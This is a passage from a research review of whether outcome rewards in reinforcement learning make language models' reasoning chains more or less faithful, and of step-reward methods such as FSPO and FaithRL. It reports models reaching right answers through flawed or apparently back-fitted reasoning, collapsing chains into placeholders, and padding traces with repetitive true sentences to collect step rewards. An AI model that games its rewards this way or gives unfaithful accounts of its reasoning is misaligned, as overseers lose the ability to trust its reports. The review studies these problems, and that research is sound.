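Wen and colleagues tested their prediction by changing how they counted successes. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is right. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning raises Pass@1, but the base model often catches up when K is large. This suggested that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce in fewer attempts.

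Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were right answers with bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the chain and the answer are both correct. If G is the number of samples and D is the number that pass both tests, then:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 10 samples have the right answer but only 1 of those has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 0.67 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.20.

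They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and in places overtook it, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier mathematics collections, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

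One of the base model's answers shows why the distinction matters. The problem is to find the probability that, when each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, some rotation puts every blue corner where a red one was. For octagons with 2, 3 and 4 blue corners, the correct numbers of suitable colourings are 28, 56 and 22. The model's counts were 20, 40 and 46. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was correct. The model may have remembered the answer and fitted the counts to it, since the errors in three wrong counts would be unlikely to cancel exactly by chance.

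These results depend on a model judge with 8 billion parameters. It assessed each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for chains that passed at least once, in most attempts or every time. They also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems and found that, in every difficult case, at least one of these three rules gave the correct classification. This test is easy to pass, because whenever the verdicts disagree, the "at least once" rule accepts the chain and the "every time" rule rejects it, so one of them must be right. Repeating the judgement also gives little protection against errors the judge consistently misses.

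A lenient judge probably didn't cause the difference on AIME, because wrongly accepting just one chain in 1,024 would give the base model a success. An overly strict judge is a more serious possibility. The judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, and the base model sometimes skips all its calculations. In one answer, it set up the volume of a tetrahedron, wrote that it had calculated the values, and gave the correct result. The judge was right to fail that chain, but training may have made the working more complete as well as more correct.

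Wen and colleagues also ran DAPO themselves and checked the model's chains of thought during training. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. After 180 training steps, the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little to fix these flaws, because when every answer in a group is right, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

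Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found a similar improvement in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K. They call a trace coherent if it reaches the right answer and GPT-4o finds no error in it. On problems that only the trained model solved, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%, but the starting figure is 0% by definition because the untrained model got those problems wrong. Problems that both models solved give a fairer comparison, and coherence improved there too, reaching up to 96%.

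However, the judge was unreliable, assigning the correct error label to only 57.8% of the responses in a human-labelled test set. Half of those responses appear to have had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no errors" would score about 50%. Samineni and colleagues caution that an argument with fewer detected errors isn't necessarily valid.

### The claim that outcome rewards increase hallucination

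Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that outcome rewards make reasoning models hallucinate more, and they support this with three theorems and a comparison of released models. (They also propose a training method, FSPO, which adds a reward for factual steps.)

Their first theorem concerns the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the model. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and g is the size of the gradient from a right answer, the variance is:

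variance = p(1 − p)g²

Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small. In absolute terms, the formula gives the opposite result. For the same g, the variance is 0.0099g² when p is 0.01 and 0.25g² when p is 0.5. What grows as successes become rare is the variance relative to the square of the average gradient:

variance / average² = (1 − p)/p

This ratio is 99 when p is 0.01 and 1 when p is 0.5, so learning from rare successes is noisy. With a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 answers would contain no right answer and give GRPO nothing to learn from. But the theorem doesn't distinguish false steps from true ones, so it doesn't show that slow or unstable learning teaches a model to make things up.

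The second theorem states that the model must keep its outputs varied to find right answers, and that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. The proof starts by requiring every untried output to keep a minimum probability. That requirement guarantees variety by itself, so the proof doesn't show that outcome rewards cause it. Varied outputs also needn't be false, since a model could try several sound methods.

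The third theorem is correct but limited. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero and provides no signal for changing that answer. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although they note in their proof that it is a minimum, since giving a right answer any probability at all would raise the expected reward. The theorem explains how a confident error can survive training, but not how training would create new errors.

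All three arguments consider only whether an output is right or wrong, so they don't contradict Wen and colleagues' theorem, which is about the chains that lead to those outputs.

For their comparison, Li and Ng paired six ordinary models with six reasoning models and tested them on three hallucination benchmarks. The reasoning models generally did worse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, on all three. There are several reasons not to blame outcome rewards for this:

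- **Most of the reasoning models hadn't had this training.** Four of the six learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Any decline in those models followed supervised training on long chains.
- **The benchmarks score answers.** TruthfulQA and HalluQA test whether a model's answer is truthful, and HaluEval-QA asks which of two answers is correct. None of them measures how many steps are false.
- **Some scores are implausible.** Guessing on HaluEval-QA should give about 50%. QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and R1-Distill-7B scored 11.6%.
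- **Another pair shows the reverse.** Li and Ng's main results include OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, an ordinary one. The reasoning model did better on all three benchmarks.

Many responses were probably incomplete or in a form that the scoring program rejected. Otherwise, a model that scores 11.6% with two choices would have to identify the right answer most of the time and pick the other one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had the same problem and scored only 38.4%.

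Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA traces in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. Faulty intermediate reasoning was the most common cause of R1's errors. But wrong answers to reasoning problems usually come from faulty reasoning, and the sample left out every case in which R1 did better. The traces help explain some of R1's failures, but they can't show whether training made its steps worse.

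### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

The strongest evidence against outcome rewards comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026). In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, they measured whether a model uses its chain of thought and whether a reader could get the answer from it, not whether the chain contains false statements.

The first measure is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut a chain after each token and record how likely the model is to give its original answer. They compare each probability with the probability after the full chain, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results. If the chance of answering 40 is 0.20 before a decisive step and 0.98 after it, the divergence at each point before the step is about 0.38. CIR is then about 0.34 if the step comes 90% of the way through the chain and about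 0.04 if it comes 10% of the way through. A low score means the model had effectively settled on its answer early.

The second is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the chain, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the chain to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers match and 0 if they don't.

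Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. In the pens trace with the made-up law, deleting 40 would still leave "36 + 4 =", so GPT-4o-mini could reach the answer and SR would probably be 1. A sound chain can also have a CIR near zero if the model would have answered correctly without it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved.

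Some chains became almost empty. One model, asked to find the point where a triangle's altitudes meet, at first explained what an altitude is. By the end of training, it wrote only that one should use the formula for that point. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

Wen and colleagues' formula helps explain this. The pressure to reason well comes from α − β, the difference in success rate between sound and flawed chains. Suppose a model can answer a question without reasoning, so that α = 0.95 and β = 0.94. If 30% of the chains are sound, their average advantage is only +0.03, compared with +1.00 in the earlier example, and the average for flawed chains is −0.01. If the two success rates are equal, sound and flawed chains earn the same average reward, so the model can keep improving at the task while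 its chain drifts.

Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by training separate models to answer without a chain. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those with chains, and were on average 5 percentage points more accurate. On the other tasks, the models with chains were 18 points more accurate. So the chains lost their content mainly on tasks where they did little to improve accuracy.

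The results also improve when reasoning matters more. On the hardest level of MATH, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In ReasoningGym, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

### A few worked examples first

Yu and colleagues next tried supervised training before the outcome rewards. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had been close to zero, and had o3-mini, a stronger model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers. The table shows approximate results after reinforcement learning.

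| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference to SR. With more examples, accuracy also improved, from about 30% with none to between 50% and 63% in the better runs. A few examples can't teach a model all eight tasks, so they probably work by changing the kind of chain it generates. Once some chains carry out the calculation in full, they can succeed more often than vague ones, and the outcome reward can then reinforce them.

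It is less clear whether the examples need to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions with errors added. They inserted six kinds of error, such as a wrong operation or a random number, and carried each error through the rest of the solution.

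After supervised training alone, the model solved 43.6% of problems in two attempts when the training solutions were clean and 13.8% when they were all corrupt. GRPO then raised both figures to about 60%. GRPO without any supervised training reached only 35%.

Misra and colleagues also tried tiny examples that showed little more than the layout of an answer. One stated that the sum of 655 and 115 is 26. Training on eight false sums like this, followed by GRPO, gave 69.3%, while eight correct ones gave 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to be better training examples than correct ones, so the difference probably reflects variation between training runs. But the results as a whole suggest that supervised examples can help mainly by teaching a format.

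These scores cover only final answers, so they don't show whether GRPO removed the false steps the model had learned or left some of them in traces that reached right answers. Repeating Yu and colleagues' experiment with corrupt solutions in place of o3-mini's, and having people check the resulting steps, would show how much of the gain in SR comes from writing out intermediate steps and how much from seeing correct ones.

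Yu and colleagues' other remedy needs no worked examples. They added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its chain, they removed paraphrases of the question and found that SR had still improved. The new chains had more concrete steps and calculations but less varied language.

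A model can raise its CIR score by making better use of its chain or by delaying its answer. Rewarding CIR could therefore encourage delay even when the model could have answered correctly at once. Neither reward checks whether a step is true, so a model could earn both with a clear chain that depends on a false claim.

### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things.

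| Study | Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Before and after outcome training, following imitation | Right answers in which people find a wrong step | No clear change |
| Wen and colleagues | Before and during DAPO training | Right answers whose chain a model judge accepts | Improved |
| Samineni and colleagues | Before and after GRPO | Right answers in which GPT-4o finds no error | Improved |
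| Li and Ng | Ordinary and reasoning models | Truthful or correct answers | Mostly worse, better for o1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Before and after GRPO | Whether the model uses its chain, and whether a reader can | Worse on many puzzles, better on hard mathematics |

The first three studies look at reasoning errors in solutions that reach the right answer, and their results conflict only mildly. Uesato and colleagues' result is too noisy to rule out a modest improvement. Their model had also learned from human solutions, which left fewer flawed chains to remove, whereas Wen and colleagues started from a base model that often reached right answers through bad reasoning.

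Yu and colleagues' results are also compatible with an improvement, because a model's chains can become more accurate on problems where it needs them while becoming emptier on puzzles it solves without them. An empty chain also contains few false statements, so a measure of process hallucination could improve while SR falls to zero.

Self-correction creates a more awkward conflict, because trace error can rise as a model gets better at reasoning. Suppose that a model makes a false step in 50 of every 100 traces and always gets the other 50 right. If it repairs one in five of the bad traces, it gets 60 answers right, and 10 of those 60 traces (17%) contain a false step. If training teaches it to repair two in five, it gets 70 right, and 20 of those 70 traces (29%) contain a false step. A measure that ignores repaired errors would not show this rise.

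Current models do seem to show this effect. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label more than 15,000 traces. When a trace on MATH-500 contained a fault, reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. Not all of these right answers came from repairing an error, because the faults included lucky guesses and skipped steps.

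On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, their figures show invalid inferences in 51.1% of the reasoning models' traces and 41.4% of the ordinary models'. The order was reversed on two collections of questions about images, with rates of 32–45% for the reasoning models and 53–55% for the ordinary models. GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which may have affected these rates.

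Comparisons like this also can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because the released models differ throughout their training. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined two versions of the open model OLMo-3 from before the reinforcement learning stage. The version trained on long reasoning traces already corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary answers. So at least some of the behaviors associated with outcome rewards can come from the examples a model is trained on beforehand.

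## Training experiments that reward correct steps

Several groups have tried to improve on outcome rewards by adding a score for the reasoning steps. Their methods differ in the scorer they use and in how heavily they penalize a false step in a trace that reaches the correct answer.

### Reversing the credit for a contradicted sentence

Li and Ng designed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, or FSPO, for questions that come with evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. It changes GRPO as follows, treating each sentence as a step:

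1. The model writes a group of traces for one question (eight in their experiments).
2. A verification model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with the evidence. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise.
3. The trace's reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average mark of its sentences.
4. GRPO turns the group's rewards into one advantage per trace, as usual.
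5. Each sentence starts with its trace's advantage. The sign changes if the advantage is positive and the mark is −1, or if the advantage is negative and the mark is +1.

In this invented example, the evidence is that Ana Ruiz, who was born in Lima, directed *The Lantern*, a film released in 1994. The question is where the film's director was born. One trace has the correct answer, "Lima", but gives the wrong date for the film. Its four marks average 0.25, so its reward is 1.25. If the other three traces in the group have rewards of 1.75, 0.25 and −0.25, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.79 and the trace's advantage is +0.63.

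| Sentence | Mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz directed *The Lantern*. | +1 | +0.63 |
| It came out in 1984. | −1 | −0.63 |
| Now, where was Ruiz born? | 0 | +0.63 |
| Ruiz was born in Lima. | +1 | +0.63 |

Training makes the false date less likely and the other three sentences more likely.

The rule also gives a positive advantage to true sentences in bad traces. The trace with a reward of 0.25 has an advantage of −0.63, but any sentence in it that the evidence supports gets +0.63. This is reasonable because a trace with a wrong answer can still contain much useful reasoning, and Misra and colleagues' small model benefited even from corrupted solutions.

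The size of the adjustment makes less sense. A false sentence gets a heavy penalty in an excellent trace but almost none in a trace close to the group average. True sentences in the worst trace of the group also get a larger boost than those in the example above.

The zero mark is a more serious weakness. Suppose the trace had included a claim that the film won a prize, and the evidence didn't mention prizes. The verifier should mark that sentence 0, so the sentence would keep its positive advantage. FSPO therefore reinforces an invented claim in a good trace unless the evidence contradicts it. The zero lowers the trace's average mark, but that penalty is spread over every sentence. Li and Ng intended the zero mark for connecting phrases such as "Wait". In GRACE, however, claims that no document supported were the most common type of unfaithful step on Wikipedia questions.

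### FSPO against plain GRPO

Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,500 mathematics problems. The verifier marked only the traces for the Wikipedia questions, and the mathematics problems used ordinary GRPO. Scores for two of the models, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, before | After FSPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | After FSPO |
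|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.2 | 89.5 | 77.5 | 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 | 75.5 | 33.1 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 | 83.0 | 36.7 | 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 | 52.0 | 12.2 | 42.0 |

These gains come from the whole training run, not just the step marks. Both models started below chance on HaluEval-QA, so part of their improvement there probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

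In a more informative comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same questions with FSPO, with plain GRPO, and with a version that adds the factuality marks to the trace's reward but never changes the sign of a sentence's advantage. In their graphs, FSPO stays above the other two methods on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. Its sentences also had higher factuality scores than GRPO's, at a similar length.

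Two later studies, one by Hu and colleagues and the other by Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), compared the methods again, with less encouraging results. The second, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Study | Model | Measure | Plain GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of seven benchmarks | 43.8 | 43.9 |
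| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average of seven benchmarks | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average of seven benchmarks | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Nie and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | Answer F1 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Answer F1 | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Answer F1 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

FSPO was clearly better for only one of the six models. Nie and colleagues describe FSPO as averaging the step scores without penalising individual steps, so their version may have left out the change of sign. Hu and colleagues followed Li and Ng's set-up closely, so differences in set-up are less likely to explain their results. But all of these scores are for answers, so FSPO could still have improved the steps.

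### FaithRL

Nie and colleagues published a method called FaithRL in February 2026. It uses the same verifier as FSPO and trains models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied passage.

If the answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets a reward of −1, even those in true sentences. If the answer is right, its tokens get +1, and the tokens in each reasoning sentence get +1 if the verifier finds the sentence faithful to the passage and −1 if not. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all tokens in the group. If that average were 0.2, the tokens in the false date in the *Lantern* trace would have an advantage of −1.2, and those in the supported sentences would have +0.8.

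The verifier cannot give a step a zero, so it should now penalize the model for the invented prize. But it also has to label "Now, where was Ruiz born?" as faithful or unfaithful, although the question makes no claim.

The second part of the method is resampling. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL cuts the trace just before it and has the model write a new continuation, so the group contains two traces with the same opening. If each trace had a single reward, −1 for the original and +1 for the new version, the rewards for the shared opening would average zero, while the old continuation would get −1 and the new one +1. Training can therefore penalize the faulty continuation without penalizing the opening. If the verifier finds nothing to cut, the model writes an extra trace from scratch, so every question has 16 traces.

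Rewarding a model for each true sentence encourages it to write true sentences that don't help. In a training example from Nie and colleagues, a model was asked which of two films had the older director. It repeatedly stated who had directed which film, adding that this "aligns with" the passage. It mentioned both directors' dates of birth but never compared them.

FaithRL uses two penalties to discourage repetition. The first uses embeddings to compare each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9, the reward for a faithful sentence is reduced by 0.2 the first time the model returns to that earlier sentence, by 0.4 the second time, and so on until the reward reaches zero. The second penalty applies to repeated word sequences.

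### What FaithRL changed

Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a different model from the verifier, check the traces sentence by sentence on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They report traces with right and wrong answers separately, which is rare in these experiments:

| Model | Unfaithful sentences, right answers | Unfaithful sentences, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, untrained | 21.0% | 40.6% |
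| R1-Distill-1.5B, FaithRL | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL | 5.4% | 11.5% |

The fall from 21.0% to 7.5% is some of the best evidence that a step reward can remove false steps from traces that reach the right answer. But it compares FaithRL with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much plain GRPO would have changed the same figure. Nie and colleagues compare the two methods in training curves for R1-Distill-1.5B on all NewsQA traces. Plain GRPO made the final answers better supported by the articles but left fewer traces free of unfaithful sentences, while FaithRL improved both measures.

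FaithRL also improved the answers. Across five datasets, it raised the average F1 from 44.9 to 62.3 for R1-Distill-1.5B, from 60.2 to 65.1 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 69.3 to 73.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. Its 23.6-point lead over plain GRPO on R1-Distill-1.5B is less convincing, because GRPO reduced that model's F1 to 38.7. Training that rewards right answers shouldn't make answers worse, so something probably went wrong in that run. FaithRL's lead on the two Qwen models was much smaller, at 1.4 and 3.8 points.

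Most of the benefit seems to depend on resampling. Without it, the share of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers that the passages supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's 66.2%, and F1 fell from 62.3 to 54.3. So the step rewards alone improved the wording or correctness of answers but barely increased the share that the passages supported.

The verifier may also have missed many false sentences. It triggered resampling for only 17% of R1-Distill-1.5B's training traces, whereas Qwen3-32B flagged at least one unfaithful sentence in 94% of the untrained model's NewsQA traces. The questions were different and the model improved during training, but the gap is large. But when master's students labelled 200 of the same model's responses by hand, the verifier had 86% precision and 83% recall.

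Nie and colleagues also tested whether false steps behind right answers can lead to errors on other questions. They collected traces that reached the right answer but contained an unfaithful sentence. For each trace, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions meant to lead the model into the same mistake, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. R1-Distill-1.5B gave an unfaithful answer to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the rate was 34% after training with FaithRL, compared with 47% after plain GRPO.

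This shows that a misleading question can sometimes turn a false step into a wrong answer. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the questions were deliberately misleading and the researchers chose the hardest one from each set of five. Equally tricky questions about parts of the passage the model had read correctly would have made a useful comparison.

### Checking a model against its other traces

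FSPO and FaithRL need evidence to compare the steps with. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published step-level self-consistency GRPO (SSC-GRPO), which is meant to correct errors about facts that the model already knows. They had found such errors to be common. If the model usually gets a fact right, its other traces for the same question should contradict the mistake.

The model being trained compares each step with the reasoning in each of the other seven traces and marks it +1 if the other trace supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 if it does neither. The step's score is the sum of these marks, weighted 0.8 for traces with right answers and 0.2 for traces with wrong answers. If three traces with right answers contradict a step and one with a wrong answer supports it, the step scores 3 × (−0.8) + 0.2 = −2.2.

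The algorithm then compares the step's score with the others in its trace and multiplies the step's advantage by a weight:

weight = 1 ± 0.05 × (score − trace mean) / trace standard deviation

The sign is plus for traces with a positive advantage and minus for those with a negative one. The weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the pens trace has an advantage of +1, and its false claim that no pens are loose scores two standard deviations below average. The claim's weight is 0.9, so it gets +0.9. A sound step one standard deviation above average gets +1.05. In a trace with an advantage of −1, the same false claim would get −1.1.

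SSC-GRPO still reinforces a false step in a successful trace, and the step keeps at least 80% of its credit. The adjustment to credit has to be small. When Hu and colleagues removed the scaling and the limits, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores on four mathematics benchmarks were close to the untrained model's.

They report better average scores than plain GRPO on seven benchmarks for all three of their models:

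| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.8 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.0 | 43.3 | 45.5 |

The largest gain, 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, depends heavily on a few problems. About four-fifths of it comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, where it amounts to six more problems solved out of 60. Each of these problems counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. Wen and colleagues criticised this kind of measure for including lucky answers.

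Hu and colleagues repeated their earlier classification of traces to see whether the method reduced the errors it targets. Context-sensitive hallucinations fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all cases. But this procedure examines only traces with wrong answers, and the share of right answers rose by almost the same amount, from 66.3% to 72.2%. Among the wrong answers alone, the share due to context-sensitive errors fell from 68% to 61%. This is a modest improvement, and without the same figures for plain GRPO, we can't tell whether the step weights caused it.

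Steps also became more consistent across traces during training. This is weak evidence, because the method rewards consistency, and any training that makes a model more accurate will tend to make its traces agree. Like RACE, the method misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The model's judgments aren't especially reliable either. Hu and colleagues compared them with GPT-4.1's on traces from a small set of training questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with 71% of the contradictions flagged by Qwen3-4B-Base and 76% of those flagged by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Checking for contradictions also makes each training step more than 40% slower.

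### Rewarding a signal from the hidden states

Sun and colleagues use neither evidence nor other traces. Their method, GRPO-R, scores a step by its Reasoning Score, which measures how much the model's predictions change in its late layers. Each step's reward is then:

reward = outcome reward (last step only) + this step's weighted score − the next step's weighted score

Suppose a three-step trace reaches the right answer, its Reasoning Scores are 2, 3 and 1, and the weight is 0.1, which worked best in their tests:

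| Step | Weighted score | Reward | Total reward from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO-R normalises the step rewards across the group, then gives each token the sum of the rewards from its own step to the last. Before normalisation, that sum is the outcome reward plus the step's own weighted score. A step with more late-layer change therefore gets slightly more credit, whether or not it is true.

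Sun and colleagues chose this form of reward because, in theory, it doesn't change which behaviour is best overall. That protects accuracy, but it also limits what the method can do. If a model always reaches the right answer through flawed steps, it already has the highest possible outcome reward, and the added terms give it no lasting reason to change. (The theory assumes fixed scores, while these scores change as the model trains.)

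The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of how the method handles very high scores, which Sun and colleagues interpret as overthinking. In the main text, a score above 4 becomes zero, so the step earns no bonus, but in the appendix it becomes 4, so the step earns the largest possible bonus.

The GRPO-R experiments trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems. GRPO-R beat plain GRPO in eight of ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in one, but most of the differences were small. On MATH-500, it solved nine more problems with one model and five more with the other. Apart from results on 30-problem AIME sets, the largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1-Distill-1.5B rose from 35.9% to 41.4%. On the test's larger extended version, the same model scored slightly lower with GRPO-R than with GRPO.

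Sun and colleagues scored only final answers. They describe the results as a reduction in hallucination but didn't check whether the trained models wrote fewer false steps. Their theorem limits how far performance can drop between training and test questions, which doesn't show that false steps became rarer. It also applies to any bounded reward, and they assume rather than prove that the Reasoning Score makes the drop smaller.

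### GRACE's training runs

Pham and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the steps directly. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first rewarding only the answer's F1 score, then adding a score from a process reward model. They had trained this reward model, also a Qwen3 model, on GRACE's labelled traces to recognise unfaithful steps. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of steps that two judges considered faithful to the documents.

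| Model | Reward | Exam questions, F1 | Wikipedia questions, F1 | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answers | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
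| 8B | Untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answers | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The conflict between improving answers and keeping steps faithful was clearest in the smallest model. Rewarding answers more than doubled its F1 on the Wikipedia questions but lowered its share of faithful steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding the step reward raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers slightly more.

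The larger models had less to gain from the step reward. It raised faithfulness by about 1 point at 4B and by 2 to 3 points at 8B, compared with rewarding answers alone. Rewarding answers alone didn't reduce faithfulness in the 4B model, so it doesn't always make steps worse.

The two judges agree closely, but they aren't independent of the training. The models that labelled the reward model's training traces included Qwen3.5-27B, which is also the Qwen judge, and a Gemma 4 model. The Qwen3 models were therefore trained with a reward model that imitates the judges later used to assess them. If those judges tend to miss a certain kind of error, both the training and the evaluation will miss it. Some of the 11-point gain at 1.7B is probably real, because the answers improved too, but human labels on a few hundred traces from each model would be a much better test.

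The faithfulness figures also combine traces with right and wrong answers, so a model might have more faithful steps simply because it answers more questions correctly. Because the measure is an average over steps, a model could also raise it by adding safe, unnecessary steps, as the model in the film example did.

### Better answers with worse traces

Step rewards can improve answers and damage the reasoning at the same time. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with several mixtures of step and answer rewards. They didn't need a model to score the steps, because a program compared each calculation with those in the human solution:

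step reward = matching steps / all steps in the trace

The program also penalised traces with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the human solution. Accuracy covers all 1,319 test questions, while the other measures cover a sample of 45.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Difference in length from the human solution | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |
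| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |

Rewarding only steps gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning traces. Palandye and colleagues report in their abstract that these traces had more valid steps and were closer in length to the human solutions, but their table shows the opposite. GPT-4o often flagged contradictions in the traces, and some repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation.

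The pens problem shows why this reward does little to discourage repetition. Its solution has two calculations, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 4 = 40. A trace that contains the first calculation twice and the second once has three matching steps out of three and receives the full reward, because the length penalty only starts above three steps.

The gain in accuracy is easier to explain. The last calculation usually contains the answer, so the step reward also rewards correct answers. It also gives partial credit for correct steps, so a weak model can learn from a question even when all its final answers are wrong.

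It is unclear why the model trained only on steps had the lowest share of matching steps, when its reward measured almost exactly that. The 45-question sample may be unrepresentative, or the length penalty may have interfered. Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once. The difference between 22% and 40% valid traces (10 traces and 18) could be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is harder to attribute to chance.

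This suggests that even a small reward for the answer can keep a step reward from misdirecting training. The opposite mixture, with 10% for steps and 90% for the answer, had the lowest accuracy of any trained version, at 49.3%. Accuracy therefore doesn't depend only on how evenly the two rewards are mixed.

### How independent the checks were

A model trained against a scorer learns to write whatever the scorer accepts, including the plausible but wrong steps that many process reward models fail to detect. If the same scorer, or a similar one, then evaluates the trained model, those errors will look like improvements.

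| Study | Model size | Scorer in training | Check on the steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ng | 7–8B | HHEM-2.1 | Average factuality score |
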